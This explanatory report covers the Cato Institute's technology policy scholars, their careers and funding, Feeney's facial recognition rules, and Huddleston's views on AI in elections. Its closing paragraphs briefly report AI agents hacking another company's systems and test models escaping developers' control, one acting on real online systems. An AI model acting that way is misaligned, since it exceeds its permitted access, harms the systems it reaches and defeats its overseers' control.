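# The Cato Institute's technology policy team and how it came to work on AI

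## Who has worked on technology at Cato, and when

The Cato Institute is a libertarian think tank in Washington, D.C., founded in 1977 by Edward H. Crane, a financial analyst. Its scholars tend to argue for free markets and against taxes and regulation, according to Annenberg Classroom's *Cato Institute*, a reference page for schools. Cato groups its technology staff and their publications under an issue area called Technology and Privacy. The area's web page, also titled *Technology and Privacy*, describes the field as privacy, identification and data security; the regulation of telecommunications, internet networks and radio spectrum; and copyright and patents. The description does not mention AI, although by early 2025 the work listed beneath it included pieces on AI and political bias, AI in policing and the electricity that AI needs. This fits how Cato came to work on AI, with people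 known for their work on regulation or online speech beginning to write about it as well, and AI specialists joining them from February 2025.

### The staff

Adam Thierer worked at Cato during its telecommunications years. *Adam Thierer*, from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, lists director of telecommunications studies at Cato among the jobs he held before becoming a senior research fellow at the Mercatus Center, a free-market research center at George Mason University in Virginia. He now works on AI at the R Street Institute, another free-market think tank, in Washington. He influenced Cato's AI work through his writing, after he had left Cato.

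Before joining Cato, Matthew Feeney was assistant editor of Reason.com, the website of a libertarian magazine. He had also worked at the *American Conservative*, for Britain's Liberal Democrats and at the Institute of Economic Affairs in London. His contributor page at Cato Unbound, Cato's online debate journal, lists him as a policy analyst. He later became director of the Project on Emerging Technologies, where he worked on new technologies and civil liberties, according to the Cato Institute's *Matthew Feeney*. Cato now lists him as a former scholar. He moved to London to become Head of Tech & Innovation at the Centre for Policy Studies, a centre-right think tank, according to his Federalist Society contributor page. Julian Sanchez, a former Washington editor of the technology site Ars Technica, also worked at Cato, studying intelligence surveillance as a senior fellow, according to WPR's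 *Julian Sanchez*.

Jennifer Huddleston trained as a lawyer. According to her profile at NetChoice, a trade association where she was policy counsel, she was previously a research fellow at Mercatus and then directed technology and innovation policy at the American Action Forum, a center-right policy group. Cato seems to have published no dated announcement of her arrival, but she held a Cato title by September 2023. She was a technology policy research fellow on 8 November 2023 and still had that title when she testified to a House subcommittee on 21 March 2024. By May 2025 she was a senior fellow.

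Jennifer Huddleston's profiles have given AI more prominence over time. At NetChoice, her subjects were data privacy, antitrust, content moderation, transportation and the regulatory state. Buzzsprout's *Jennifer Huddleston*, a podcast guest page from her time as senior fellow, lists antitrust, content moderation and privacy, but not AI. Her current Cato Institute profile, *Jennifer Huddleston*, lists AI first. She was working on AI before her profiles reflected it, and had been giving Congress her views on the subject since 2023.

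David Inserra was at Cato by October 2023. He is a fellow for free expression and technology, and he came to AI because chatbots produce speech. Before Cato, he spent four years on the content policy teams of Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. According to the Cato Institute's *David Inserra*, he wrote and enforced Meta's rules on hate speech, violent speech and restricted goods, and supported its Oversight Board, the outside body that reviews Meta's decisions about what to remove.

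Matthew Mittelsteadt was the first of the AI specialists. Cato announced his hiring on 20 February 2025 in *New Cybersecurity and AI Scholar Joins Cato* (2025), and Axios' *Tech Policy* (2025) reported two weeks later that he had come from Mercatus. He had a master's degree in cybersecurity and had worked in healthcare IT, so his background was more technical than his colleagues'. He stayed less than a year, and by January 2026 Cato listed him as a former fellow.

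Kevin Frazier followed part-time on 6 February 2026, when the Cato Institute (2026) named him an adjunct research fellow. He kept his other posts as one of the leaders of a program on AI and law at the University of Texas and as a senior fellow at the Abundance Institute, a pro-technology nonprofit. At Cato he covers regulatory design, innovation policy and constitutional law as they apply to AI.

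Juan Londoño was a policy analyst at Cato by May 2026. His previous job was chief regulatory analyst at the Taxpayers Protection Alliance, a group that campaigns for lower taxes and less regulation, where his work included AI. Before that, according to the Cato Institute's page *Juan Londoño*, he studied immersive technologies such as virtual reality at the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, and technology policy at the American Action Forum.

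Several of these people have worked for the same few employers outside Cato. Thierer, Huddleston and Mittelsteadt all worked at Mercatus, and Huddleston and Londoño both worked at the American Action Forum. *Advancing Liberty* (2026), part of the institute's annual report, describes finding specialists from outside Cato's usual hiring networks as one of its managers' most significant challenges. The passage does not mention AI, but the technology team seems to have had this difficulty, since it lost its first AI specialist within a year and then took on an adjunct.

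### Where they publish

Most of the team's output on current events appears on the institute's blog, Cato at Liberty, where the team responds quickly to bills, court rulings and elections. Londoño, for example, published *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach to AI Policy* (2026) on 13 November, ten days after the midterm elections, and Huddleston published *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* (2026) four days later. In September, Frazier had posted *A Constitutional Yellow Light on a FINRA for AI* (2026), a constitutional argument about proposals to give AI a regulator modeled on the body that oversees American stockbrokers.

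Cato's Briefing Papers are short studies with notes, written to set out a position for policymakers. Its Policy Analyses are longer, numbered studies. Inserra published in three forms within eight months: a blog post in December 2023 on a lawsuit over government pressure on the media, a Policy Analysis in May 2024 that was a guide to content moderation, and a Briefing Paper in July 2024 on AI and free expression. The Briefing Paper ends with a notice that the views are the author's own and that nothing in it is an attempt to help or hinder a bill.

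A witness at a congressional hearing submits written testimony and answers questions, as Huddleston did in March 2024 on President Biden's executive order on AI. A statement for the record is written evidence that a committee adds to its hearing without the author having to appear. Huddleston wrote *AI, Elections & Democracy* (2023) for a less common setting, the Senate AI Insight Forums, where Senate leaders heard from outside experts before drafting any legislation.

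Cato also reaches a wider public through podcasts, events and columns. The Cato Daily Podcast runs short interviews with staff. In one episode, *X (and More) Banned in Brazil*, Inserra discussed a Brazilian court's ban on the social network X. In another, Huddleston discussed a television program about AI by Oprah Winfrey for thirteen minutes. Cato's events bring in outside speakers, and a second podcast carries some of the recordings. Some events cover surveillance, which Cato still works on. In October 2026 Patrick Eddington, who writes on the subject, organized the panel *The Domestic-Foreign Electronic Surveillance Nexus* as part of a week of surveillance events. Huddleston's columns have run in *USA Today*, *National Review*, the *Los Angeles Times* and elsewhere.

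Blog posts and columns are opinion written to a deadline, so a reader who wants to check the evidence behind a claim will usually do better with a Briefing Paper, a Policy Analysis or written testimony.

### Permissionless innovation and the precautionary approach

Permissionless innovation is the principle that people may build and use a new technology by default, and that government should restrict it only once someone has shown harm. Under the precautionary approach, government restricts the technology until its makers show that they have the risks under control. Supporters of either can accept some rules, but they disagree about who must prove what before a technology's effects are known.

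In *Artificial Intelligence Regulation Threatens Free Expression*, Inserra (2024) applies the distinction to AI. His clearest example of precaution is a framework from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal that would require AI developers to get a license. He also counts Biden's October 2023 executive order as precautionary because it starts from the premise that AI's benefits depend on first mitigating its risks. That stretches the term, since the order made developers of the most powerful models report their safety tests to the government but did not make them wait for approval.

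Inserra wants the state to enforce existing laws rather than take a precautionary approach, and otherwise to rely on soft law, which is non-binding governance such as voluntary codes of conduct and third-party certification. He also favors better public education about AI and competition between AI products. On this view, prosecutors do not need an AI statute to charge someone who uses a chatbot to commit fraud, because fraud is already a crime. Inserra also expects people to adapt, as most learned to ignore "Nigerian prince" email scams.

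As the email example shows, waiting for proof of harm works well when the first harms are small and people can learn from them, but badly when the first harm is a catastrophe. Inserra partly concedes this. He thinks autonomous weapons justify extreme caution, and he wants companies to stop their models from giving out malware or instructions for bioweapons. But somebody has to decide which uses count as exceptions before the harm has happened, and that is a precautionary judgment. So the practical dispute is over how long the list of exceptions should be, and Inserra says little in his paper about how to draw it up.

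Inserra took the concept of permissionless innovation from Thierer, and where he introduces it he cites a study that Thierer wrote for R Street in April 2023. He cites nine of Thierer's works across 10 of the paper's 42 notes, including one written with the technology lawyer Neil Chilson. He uses them on the weakness of Europe's technology industry, the faults of the executive order, the federal agencies that already police AI and the danger of state laws. Those subjects make up most of the half of his argument that deals with regulation. For the half that deals with speech, he relies more on the Future of Free Speech, a research group whose staff had compared the content rules of the main chatbots.

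The notes in one paper are weak evidence about a whole team, but Huddleston also discussed permissionless innovation, as a Cato senior fellow, on *The Lunch Hour with Federal Newswire*. Inserra and Thierer use the same courtroom metaphor. Inserra wrote in 2024 that most AI applications should be considered innocent until proven guilty. More than a year later, Thierer told a congressional committee that European regulators treat technology entrepreneurs as guilty until proven innocent.

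### Industry careers and money

Among Cato's technology scholars, Inserra came from Meta and Huddleston from NetChoice, a trade association of internet companies including Amazon, Google and Meta. NetChoice opposes much of the regulation proposed for its members. In May 2023, for example, the *Washington Post* reported that NetChoice and two similar groups had sent letters, lobbyists and witnesses to oppose children's online safety bills in Maryland, Minnesota, Nevada and other states. The Tech Oversight Project, a campaign group critical of the large technology companies, quotes the report in *Kids Online Safety Act* (2024). NetChoice has since become active on AI. In January 2026 one of its vice presidents and Thierer both signed Americans for Prosperity's *AFP Federal AI Preemption Coalition Letter* (2026), on whether federal law should displace state AI laws.

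Critics have written more about Cato's donors than about its scholars' careers. Perez and Zelina (2019) reported in *Facebook, Google, Amazon are ramping up their secretive influence campaigns in D.C.* that Google and Facebook had both given money to Cato and the American Action Forum. The companies named the recipients but not the amounts. The article mentioned the donations alongside a Cato paper urging skepticism about predictions of lasting monopoly in Silicon Valley.

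Critics on the right complained that money from tech companies bought silence. In June 2020 Google threatened to remove the *Federalist*, a conservative website, from its advertising platform. Ben Domenech, the site's co-founder, said that nobody at Cato or the American Enterprise Institute had defended it, and called the think tanks "wholly owned subsidiaries of Big Tech." Senator Ted Cruz repeated the charge. Cato did not respond to the *Washington Times* (Lovelace 2020, *Populist conservatives feel abandoned in rift against Big Tech companies*). A year later the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, published *Working the Refs*, a database of recipients, which listed Mercatus among 58 organizations that had taken money from all three of Google, Facebook and Amazon.

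*Funding Sources*, a standing statement from Cato, says that the institute takes no government money and does no contract research, that donors do not direct its work, and that its board oversees a yearly disclosure of conflicts of interest by directors and staff. Cato also takes no institutional positions, so the views in a Cato paper belong to its author. However, the statement mentions an internal review that checks research and commentary for consistency with the institute's mission. Independence from donors does not make Cato neutral about regulation, and Cato does not claim otherwise.

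The accounts support Cato on the main point, that it does not depend on Google. According to the unaudited *Fiscal Year 2026 Financial Results*, corporations gave $1.93 million of Cato's $74.3 million total revenue, or 2.6 percent, while individuals gave $48.1 million. These figures leave some questions open because Cato does not break down the corporate sum by donor, and a technology executive's personal gift would count as individual money. Although $1.93 million is a small sum for Cato, it would be a lot for a technology team of this size.

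None of these critics showed that a donation had changed what a Cato scholar wrote, and all of them wrote before the present team arrived. Inserra's paper doesn't fit well with the simplest version of the charge, because in it he accuses Google of putting ideology before accuracy in its Gemini chatbot, and large companies of agreeing to AI rules because the rules would keep smaller competitors out.

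## Matthew Feeney: limits on government surveillance

While Matthew Feeney directed Cato's Project on Emerging Technologies, much of his writing was about what police could do with new devices. He thought a technology threatens liberty chiefly when the state uses it, so he wanted the law to restrict police and federal agencies while leaving private companies free to innovate. In written evidence to a House subcommittee in July 2021, Feeney called facial recognition one of the most concerning technologies for civil liberties. In the same document, he looked forward to it shortening lines at train stations and helping people with poor sight, and said it would be regrettable if worries about the state held those uses back.

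### Cameras, drones and the Fourth Amendment

Feeney supported some police technology. In the Cato Institute paper *Watching the Watchmen* (Feeney 2015), he favored body cameras because the footage can expose misconduct by officers. He drew on an experiment in Rialto, California, where researchers assigned 489 police shifts to have cameras and 499 to go without. Officers used force 8 times on the shifts with cameras and 17 times on the others. Feeney found the result reassuring but hardly conclusive, since it came from one small department whose chief had also been making other reforms.

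A year later, in *Caution needed in the use of police body cameras*, Feeney (2016) warned that the same cameras could be used to surveil the public if officers ran facial recognition on the footage. Two advocacy groups had scored 50 departments' camera policies, and none sharply limited this. He saw no need for a ban but asked that police run facial recognition searches only on reasonable suspicion.

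In *Surveillance Takes Wing*, published that December, Feeney (2016) explained why he looked to legislatures rather than courts. The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches, and since 1967 judges have largely decided what counts as a search by asking whether the person had a reasonable expectation of privacy. Feeney objected that this test is circular, because people learn what privacy to expect from court rulings, which rest on what people expect. He also disliked some of its results. In *California v. Ciraolo* (1986), the Supreme Court let police fly over a man's fenced backyard at 1,000 feet without a warrant to look for marijuana, and drones make such flights cheaper and easier.

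In *United States v. Jones* (2012), where police had tracked a car by GPS for four weeks, some justices suggested in two concurring opinions that watching someone in public for long enough can amount to a search. Lawyers call this focus on the sum of a person's movements the mosaic theory. Feeney illustrated it with a married man who buys flowers, picks up a young woman and drives to a motel, all in plain view. But he doubted that judges could say how much observation amounts to a search. In a Cato Institute paper, he therefore proposed fixed rules for police drones. Police would need a warrant for surveillance, would have to delete footage of no evidential interest after 90 days, and could not arm the drones. They could use biometric software only in violent-crime investigations, and could search only a database of people convicted of violent crimes.

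Feeney wanted private drones to flourish. The Cato Institute (2021) announced in its September/October newsletter that he had edited *Eyes to the Sky*, a book of essays on commercial drones and aerial surveillance. Thierer endorsed the book on its web page, calling the essays a roadmap for drone innovation.

### The rules for facial recognition

A facial recognition program reduces a photograph of a face to a set of numbers and compares them with the numbers for other faces. Developers use machine learning to train it to recognize which faces match. When a phone checks its owner's face, the program compares it with only one stored picture. To identify a stranger, police compare the face with a whole database, and the program returns the closest matches with a score for each. Somebody has to set a threshold score, below which the program reports no match. Lowering it makes the program less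 likely to miss the right person but more likely to return the wrong one.

A detective can run such a search after a crime, using a still from a security camera, and has time to check the result. A live system runs a search on everyone who passes the camera, and officers may have only seconds to act on a match.

The *Congressional Digest*, which printed an excerpt of Feeney's article on whether to ban police use of facial recognition as *Facial Recognition* (2020), dates the article to 13 May 2019, the day before San Francisco passed its ban. The Foundation for Economic Education (FEE), a libertarian group, reprinted the full text as *Should Police Be Able to Use Facial Recognition Technology?* (2019). It lists five conditions, beginning with a prohibition on live identification. The other four reappear, with some changes, in the July 2021 evidence. By then, 20 federal agencies had reported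 using the technology in a survey by the GAO (2021), Congress's audit office. Most of the billions of pictures these agencies could search showed law-abiding people. Feeney called this the "perpetual lineup," a name he borrowed from researchers at Georgetown.

His main safeguard limits whose pictures police may search. The database could hold only pictures of people with outstanding warrants for violent or other serious crimes, though relatives could add a picture of a missing person. Police would have to purge it regularly. Developers could still train the software on other people's faces, because the rule covers only the database that police search. GAO told the same hearing that federal agencies use facial recognition to identify unknown people in photos or videos. Under Feeney's rule, this would work only for people already in the database, so police could find known fugitives but would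 rarely identify a new suspect.

Feeney also wanted the source code and the datasets used to build the system to be public, partly so that outsiders could look for racial bias. His demand for the datasets is hard to reconcile with the rest of his argument, because they contain photographs of people's faces and publishing them would help anyone who wanted to build another surveillance tool.

Under the public hearing rule, an agency would have to announce its plans, explain how the technology works and allow time for comment, for example six months. Residents could not veto the plans. Feeney (2020) had complained in *Facial recognition technology is getting out of control* that Baltimore police worked with an aerial surveillance company without telling even local officials.

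The last safeguard would delay use until police could demonstrate "at least a 95 percent identity confidence threshold" across groups defined by race, gender and age. In 2019 Feeney described a test by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) in which Amazon's software wrongly matched 28 members of Congress, 11 of them African American. Amazon replied that the testers had set the threshold at 80 percent instead of the 95 it recommended. But a threshold setting does not by itself measure how often the matches are wrong. If Feeney meant that the system should be right 95 percent of the time, the standard is too weak for crowds, because a program that wrongly flagged 5 percent of innocent people would flag 500 in a crowd of 10,000.

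The 2021 list leaves out the ban on live identification. Feeney probably still supported the ban, since he had repeated it in his 2020 column and put it back in 2022, but a legislator who read only the 2021 list would not have known that.

### A police camera at a protest

Suppose an officer with a body camera is filming a march of 2,000 people when one marcher stabs another. Under the 2019 rules, the camera may record the marchers but may not identify them as they pass. Detectives may later compare the attacker's face with the database, which will give them a name if the attacker already has a warrant out for a violent crime. Otherwise, they have to identify the attacker by ordinary means, such as witnesses. They may not search driver's license photos or use the app from Clearview AI, a company that has collected billions of pictures from websites. Under the 2021 list as written, the camera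 could also scan the march live for people with warrants.

The other marchers stay anonymous because their pictures are not in the database. In 2019 Feeney asked whether people would still go to protests, religious gatherings, gun shows or abortion clinics if police cameras could recognize them there. He considered this a serious concern even if the software never made a mistake. His rules limit the database but not whose face police may submit, so detectives could still run all 2,000 faces through it. Requiring reasonable suspicion, as he proposed in 2016, would close this gap, but he dropped that requirement from his later lists.

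### Ban or regulate

Many campaigners wanted police to stop using facial recognition altogether. On the day of the July 2021 hearing, Fight for the Future's *Facial recognition is doing harm right now* (2021) urged lawmakers to pass the Biometric Technology Moratorium Act. Some libertarians were nearly as wary. Ciaramella (2021) wrote in *No Facial Recognition Tech for Cops*, published in Feeney's old magazine, that "a sloppy panopticon is almost as dangerous as an effective one." Feeney's Baltimore example also supports the case for a ban. A department that hides a surveillance program from city officials may not purge its database faithfully, and outsiders can check a ban more easily than a purge.

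Feeney was closer to the campaigners than his opposition to a complete ban suggests. In 2019 he thought San Francisco's ban appropriate for the time being, and he accepted that his own conditions might make police use "very rare or perhaps even nonexistent." But he doubted that a ban was the best policy once proper rules existed. In 2020 he compared facial recognition to wiretapping, which helps police solve serious crimes but requires a judge's approval.

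By 2022 he could also point to Virginia, where lawmakers were about to lift a strict ban they had passed the year before. Officials elsewhere planned similar reversals because they feared rising violent crime. A Cato blog post, reprinted as the Washington Examiner's *Regulate facial recognition, don't ban it* (2022), blamed a false choice between a ban and unchecked use. (The reprint has no byline, but its writer claims the 2019 list as their own.) Virginia is good evidence that bans may not last, but weaker evidence for Feeney's alternative, since rules that leave police almost nothing to use would probably come under the same pressure when crime rises.

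Others took positions on either side of Feeney's. Thierer suggested that San Francisco's ban might be a "technopanic," according to Reason's *Are We Seeing Early Signs of a Facial Recognition Technopanic?* (2019). Brookings' *What are the proper limits on police use of facial recognition?* recommended Feeney's list, especially its prohibition on live use, as an alternative to an outright ban, but left room for a temporary moratorium.

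The civil-rights case starts from unequal harm. In December 2019 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) reported that the 189 algorithms it studied falsely identified African American and Asian faces 10 to 100 times more often than white ones, as Ciaramella recounts. *Recognizing the Threats* (2021), the Center for Democracy & Technology's call for a moratorium, cites three Black men whom police wrongly arrested after false matches. One of them, Robert Williams of Detroit, spent 30 hours in custody after software matched him to a shoplifting suspect, and he testified at the July hearing. ITIF (2019), which opposes bans, had argued before the NIST study came out that accuracy varies widely between systems. That is true, but people are still at risk of wrongful arrest where police use the less accurate ones.

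Feeney accepted that police surveillance had often fallen on minorities, but he did not think this justified a ban. He relied instead on open code, testing across demographic groups and the small database. The database would probably have helped Williams most, because he had no warrant against him and so would not have been in it, however bad the software. The remaining errors would fall on people with warrants and those who look like them, so any racial bias in who gets a warrant would also affect who is misidentified. None of Feeney's lists forbids police to arrest someone on a match alone.

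### How far this was AI policy

Facial recognition relies on machine learning, and the New Jersey State Policy Lab's *Slowing Down Artificial Intelligence in Policing* (2026) treats it as a leading example of AI in policing. Feeney wrote about it as surveillance policy, a question of searches and state power. His database limit and public hearing would make just as much sense if officers matched faces to photographs themselves. Only the rules on code, data and testing concern how the software works.

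Feeney (2021) came closer to AI policy in *Deepfake Laws Risk Creating More Problems Than They Solve*, a paper for the Federalist Society's Regulatory Transparency Project. He explained how one part of a deep learning system generates fake images while another tries to detect them, and each improves by training against the other. He argued that the results pose no new kind of problem, because people have been faking photographs since 1840. He acknowledged serious harm, such as the fake pornography that spread after the Indian journalist Rana Ayyub criticized the governing party, but he also described a documentary that used the technique to hide the faces of gay Chechens fleeing persecution. He thought the government interest behind California's and Texas's laws against deepfakes of candidates before elections was not strong enough to justify limiting political speech.

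Within one year, Feeney took a precautionary approach to police, arguing that they should have to show a system worked before using it, and favored something close to permissionless innovation for everyone else. The two positions are consistent if the main danger is the state's power to arrest and punish. Huddleston's later preference for existing law resembles Feeney's view of deepfakes, and Londoño's 2026 call for limits on government power over AI companies reflects a similar distrust of the state.

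### Surveillance work after Feeney

Patrick Eddington was already working on surveillance at Cato while Feeney was there. On the podcast episode *How New Technology Is Changing Law Enforcement*, Feeney mentioned that Eddington was compiling a timeline of a century of government surveillance. Eddington is a former CIA imagery analyst and congressional adviser, according to the Cato Institute's *Patrick G. Eddington*. AI was also becoming an explicit part of Cato's work on policing. In December 2024, the institute held an online forum on AI in law enforcement, the Cato Institute's *Human vs. Machine* (2024).

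In October 2025 Eddington warned about Mobile Fortify, an app that lets immigration agents identify people by pointing a phone at their faces. His article on the Cato Institute's website (2025) cites reports that agents in Chicago had scanned young people on bicycles and demanded a scan from a driver who had said they were a U.S. citizen. Laperruque (2025) writes in *ICE's Reckless Reliance on Facial Recognition Puts Us All In Danger* that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) had previously used facial recognition only in investigations. The agency therefore went beyond the limit that Feeney proposed in 2019.

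Eddington wrote that no federal law governed facial recognition and that immigration law neither allowed nor prohibited involuntary scans. He wanted a federal ban unless Congress expressly authorized the technology, and then only for finding a particular person in connection with a violent crime. Feeney, by contrast, would have let police use it once they met his conditions. Eddington also wanted to bar arrests based on a match alone, which Feeney's lists did not do. That rule mattered here because ICE officials had described an apparent match as "definitive," even against a birth certificate, according to a senior congressman cited by Jay Stanley of the ACLU.

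Eddington then imagined federal monitors demanding face scans outside polling places, and urged states to ban the technology within a mile of polling places. He cited no plan for such scans and said they would have no legal basis.

His concern about scale has better support. In June 2026, NPR's *Some local police have access to an ICE facial recognition app* described a similar app for local police working with ICE, under a program that includes about 1,300 agencies. The app compares faces with more than 250 million government records, including visa records, and the government keeps the photos for 15 years, even those of citizens. Feeney had proposed a much narrower database, of wanted people. Eddington told NPR that the app was "a Bill of Rights disaster pretty much waiting to happen." The Department of Homeland Security said its methods were constitutional. But its secretary, Markwayne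 Mullin, had told Congress that month that the department had used facial recognition on protesters and had identified people from protests in Oregon at later ones in Newark. Feeney had asked in 2019 how such identification would affect protest.

Eddington has also pressed Congress to address the commercial data that agencies buy and can use to track Americans. In an op-ed that the Cato Institute publicized, he argued that lawmakers should do so while debating Section 702, which allows the government to collect foreigners' communications without individual warrants. Such purchases are a problem for Feeney's division between public and private uses. He had wanted to keep police from using Clearview's app but had not asked lawmakers to stop the company from collecting the pictures. A company that holds such data can sell it to an agency that no rule yet covers.

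## Jennifer Huddleston: existing law first, narrow rules second

Feeney argued in 2021 that deepfakes posed no new kind of problem. Two years later, Jennifer Huddleston made a similar case about AI in general and turned it into a procedure legislators could follow. She described this procedure in two texts on elections, which she wrote for the Senate six weeks apart.

The September 2023 text was a statement for the record. *AI and the Future of Our Elections* (2023), the Senate Committee on Rules and Administration's official record of a hearing on 27 September, lists it among the documents that follow the testimony. Huddleston was not one of the five witnesses, so no senator questioned her about it. She wrote the November text, *Statement of Jennifer Huddleston* (2023), for the AI Insight Forum on elections convened by Senator Chuck Schumer, then majority leader.

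### The existing-law test

Huddleston starts from the claim that AI is a general-purpose technology, meaning one with uses across most of the economy. In September, Huddleston defined AI as a computer or robot that can do tasks associated with human intelligence and discernment. That definition covers autocorrect and translation software as well as ChatGPT, so a law against deepfakes that used it would regulate those tools too.

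She then asks who causes the harm. She thinks it is usually a person with bad intentions, and that AI is only the tool. She had already made this point in an op-ed while at her previous employer, NetChoice, which promoted it as *AI is a tool not a villain*. Her opponents accepted some of this argument. Maya Wiley, who leads a coalition of more than 240 civil rights organizations and wanted new laws, also called technology a tool.

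But AI can mislead voters even when nobody intends to deceive them, and then there is no one to punish under election law. Senator Amy Klobuchar, who chaired the September hearing, had asked ChatGPT to write a tweet about a polling place in Bloomington, Minnesota, where lines were sometimes long. The tweet directed voters to 1234 Elm Street, but Bloomington has no such polling place.

When a person is to blame, Huddleston wants legislators to check whether existing law already forbids what that person did. Her examples are defamation law and the rules of the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces campaign finance law. She also wants legislators to look for outdated rules that block a better technical solution, so the review could lead to less regulation.

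When existing law does not cover a harm, Huddleston accepts a new rule if it is limited to one specific use of AI. She applies this standard even within a field as small as election law. Licensing AI developers would not meet it, because a license covers the technology regardless of how people use it.

This procedure puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes a rule, in keeping with permissionless innovation. Its results depend largely on which harms count as already addressed by law. A statute can forbid something but have little effect if the offenders are anonymous or officials at the responsible agency cannot agree to act. Huddleston says almost nothing about enforcement in either text.

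### Labels on election advertisements

If Congress required a warning label on every campaign ad made with AI, the rule would cover ads that used AI for routine tasks. Translating an English ad into Spanish, adding captions for deaf viewers, removing a disruption from a shot or spell-checking a script would all require the label. In November Huddleston added photo filters and GIFs to the list. An ad with a fabricated speech by an opponent would carry the same label as a captioned one, and voters who saw the label everywhere would soon stop noticing it.

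Huddleston also objected on constitutional grounds. The First Amendment protects political advertising, and truth-in-advertising laws do not apply to it, so campaigns are largely free to mislead. The government may intervene only narrowly and for a compelling reason, and she considered both censorship and compelled speech possible forms of intervention. Campaigns' freedom to mislead is in tension with her reliance on existing law, because a law that allows them to lie does nothing about a convincing fake unless the fake is defamatory or breaks an FEC rule.

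The FEC's fraud rule was narrow, as Trevor Potter told the September hearing (Potter 2023, *Statement of Trevor Potter*). Potter, a former Republican chairman of the commission, runs the Campaign Legal Center, which campaigns for stricter election law. The rule bars federal candidates and their agents from posing as another candidate or party in a damaging way, and bars anyone from fraudulently raising money in a candidate's name. An outside group that supported Ron DeSantis had recently run an ad in which an AI copy of Donald Trump's voice read out one of Trump's posts. Because the group was not a candidate, the first part of the rule would have applied only if the group was acting as a candidate's agent. Since 2004 the FEC had been asking Congress to widen the rule.

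A fake video from that year's Chicago mayoral race is a harder case for Huddleston. In the video, posted by an anonymous account, candidate Paul Vallas seemed to say that police could once kill 17 or 18 people without anyone minding. Thousands of people reportedly watched it before it came down. The harm came from a bad actor, as her test assumes, but the FEC rule covers only federal races. Defamation law might have applied, but the campaign would have needed to identify the poster before suing, and a court would have been very unlikely to rule before the vote.

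Potter wanted Congress to widen the FEC's rule, prohibit the use of AI to defraud voters, and require a disclaimer where AI had *materially* altered or created an ad's content. Much of Huddleston's objection doesn't apply to that disclaimer, because translation and spell-checking would not normally trigger it. One of the bills Klobuchar described was narrower still, covering ads with AI-generated images. Huddleston's argument is strong against a label on all AI use but much weaker against these proposals, which come close to the narrow rule she says she would accept.

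Somebody would still have to decide which changes are material. Removing a passing truck from the background of a rally probably isn't material and doubling the crowd probably is, but campaigns would argue over the cases in between. The FEC was badly placed to settle such arguments, because it had deadlocked that summer over whether it could regulate deceptive AI ads at all.

### Social norms and the 2026 midterms

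Huddleston relied on platforms and the public rather than a mandatory label. She predicted in September 2023 that norms and best practices would adapt "in a far quicker way than top-down law could." Google had just announced that political advertisers must disclose AI content, and she expected other platforms to set their own rules. She also thought people might learn to treat deepfakes as an annoyance, like spam email, and check the context of a video before believing it.

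She was right about speed, at least at first, because Google announced its rule when senators had only just introduced one of their main bills. Potter's complaint that the FEC had taken more than a decade to update its disclaimer rules for digital ads also supports her point. But he pointed out that Google's rule had no effect on Facebook or X, and apparently did not cover unpaid videos on Google's own YouTube. Google could also change the rule at any time.

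Wiley had watched the platforms through two elections and doubted that they would enforce their own rules. She told the committee that her coalition had written to the major platforms in May and October 2022, asking them to apply their existing policies on election falsehoods consistently, and that they took no meaningful steps (Wiley 2023, *Testimony of Maya Wiley*). YouTube had cut its team to one person handling misinformation policy for the whole world, and in June 2023 it began allowing false claims about the 2020 election again. So platforms can adapt quickly but still move away from what Huddleston hoped for.

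Three years after Huddleston's prediction, disclosure had not become the norm in the 2026 midterm campaigns. By 11 October, the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had found 220 campaign videos made at least partly with AI. More than 70 percent did not disclose it, according to Fortune's *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (2026).

That is a poor result for voluntary disclosure, but it does not measure how many voters were deceived. Some campaigns had used AI in place of stock footage, the kind of harmless use that Huddleston did not want to label. Others had made deepfakes, including a fabricated monologue by a Texas Senate candidate. A count of missing labels includes both kinds of video. To test her main claim, researchers would need to know how many of the unlabeled videos showed events that never happened, and how many viewers believed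 them.

Even if viewers do become more skeptical, their skepticism creates a problem that Huddleston did not discuss. Steve Simon, Minnesota's secretary of state, told the September hearing about the "liar's dividend," a term he took from the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute. Once people know that any video could be fake, they can dismiss a real one they dislike. Spam is a poor comparison here because few people lose anything important by ignoring a genuine email.

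AI can also persuade people without faking anything. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, found that AI out-persuaded debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Learning to spot fake videos would not protect anyone from this. By Huddleston's test, the law should probably leave this kind of persuasion alone, because persuading people is legal and is most of what campaigns do. The study measured arguments and donations rather than votes, so it does not show that chatbots have swung an election. But both of her Senate texts are mainly about AI that makes or edits campaign material, and they contain little about AI that can argue with each voter separately.

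### President Biden's executive order

Huddleston's statement to the November forum did not mention Biden's executive order on AI, which he had signed nine days earlier, but she discussed it in her House testimony in March 2024. The order's rule on reporting safety tests applied to developers before anyone had misused their technology, the reverse of the sequence she had given the Senate.

Huddleston's test is least convincing when applied to reports on whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon. In her view, the harm would come from the person who made the weapon, and making one is already illegal. This gives her a reason to object to the reporting rule. But a safety report might allow someone to prevent an attack, while a prosecution afterward would come too late.

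### Catastrophic risk

By September 2026, people were worrying about AI itself as well as its users. *Making Sense of AI Dread?* (Barrett, 2026) recounts that AI agents created by OpenAI hacked into another company's systems in July. In September, a former Anthropic employee said the company's products could destroy humankind by 2030, and on the 12th Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower AI development.

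Huddleston (2026) replied two days later in *No, AI Is Not About to End the World*. According to the summary on Cato's website, "we've found better solutions to the concerns," which balance the risks without shutting down innovation. The claim in the title is easier to defend than the claim about better solutions. Gary Marcus, a longstanding critic of the AI companies, also rejected the 2030 prediction that week. But in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) added that AI was already doing harm and that many of its risks were real.

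Juan Londoño had made the team's detailed case against a pause a month earlier. Senator Bernie Sanders had asked Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to stop development, citing incidents in which models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta got out of their developers' control during tests. In *Senator Sanders' Call for an AI Pause Conflates Different Issues*, Londoño (2026) blamed the incidents at Anthropic and Meta on the testers, who had accidentally given the models internet access. Anthropic's model treated the real systems it found online as part of the exercise.

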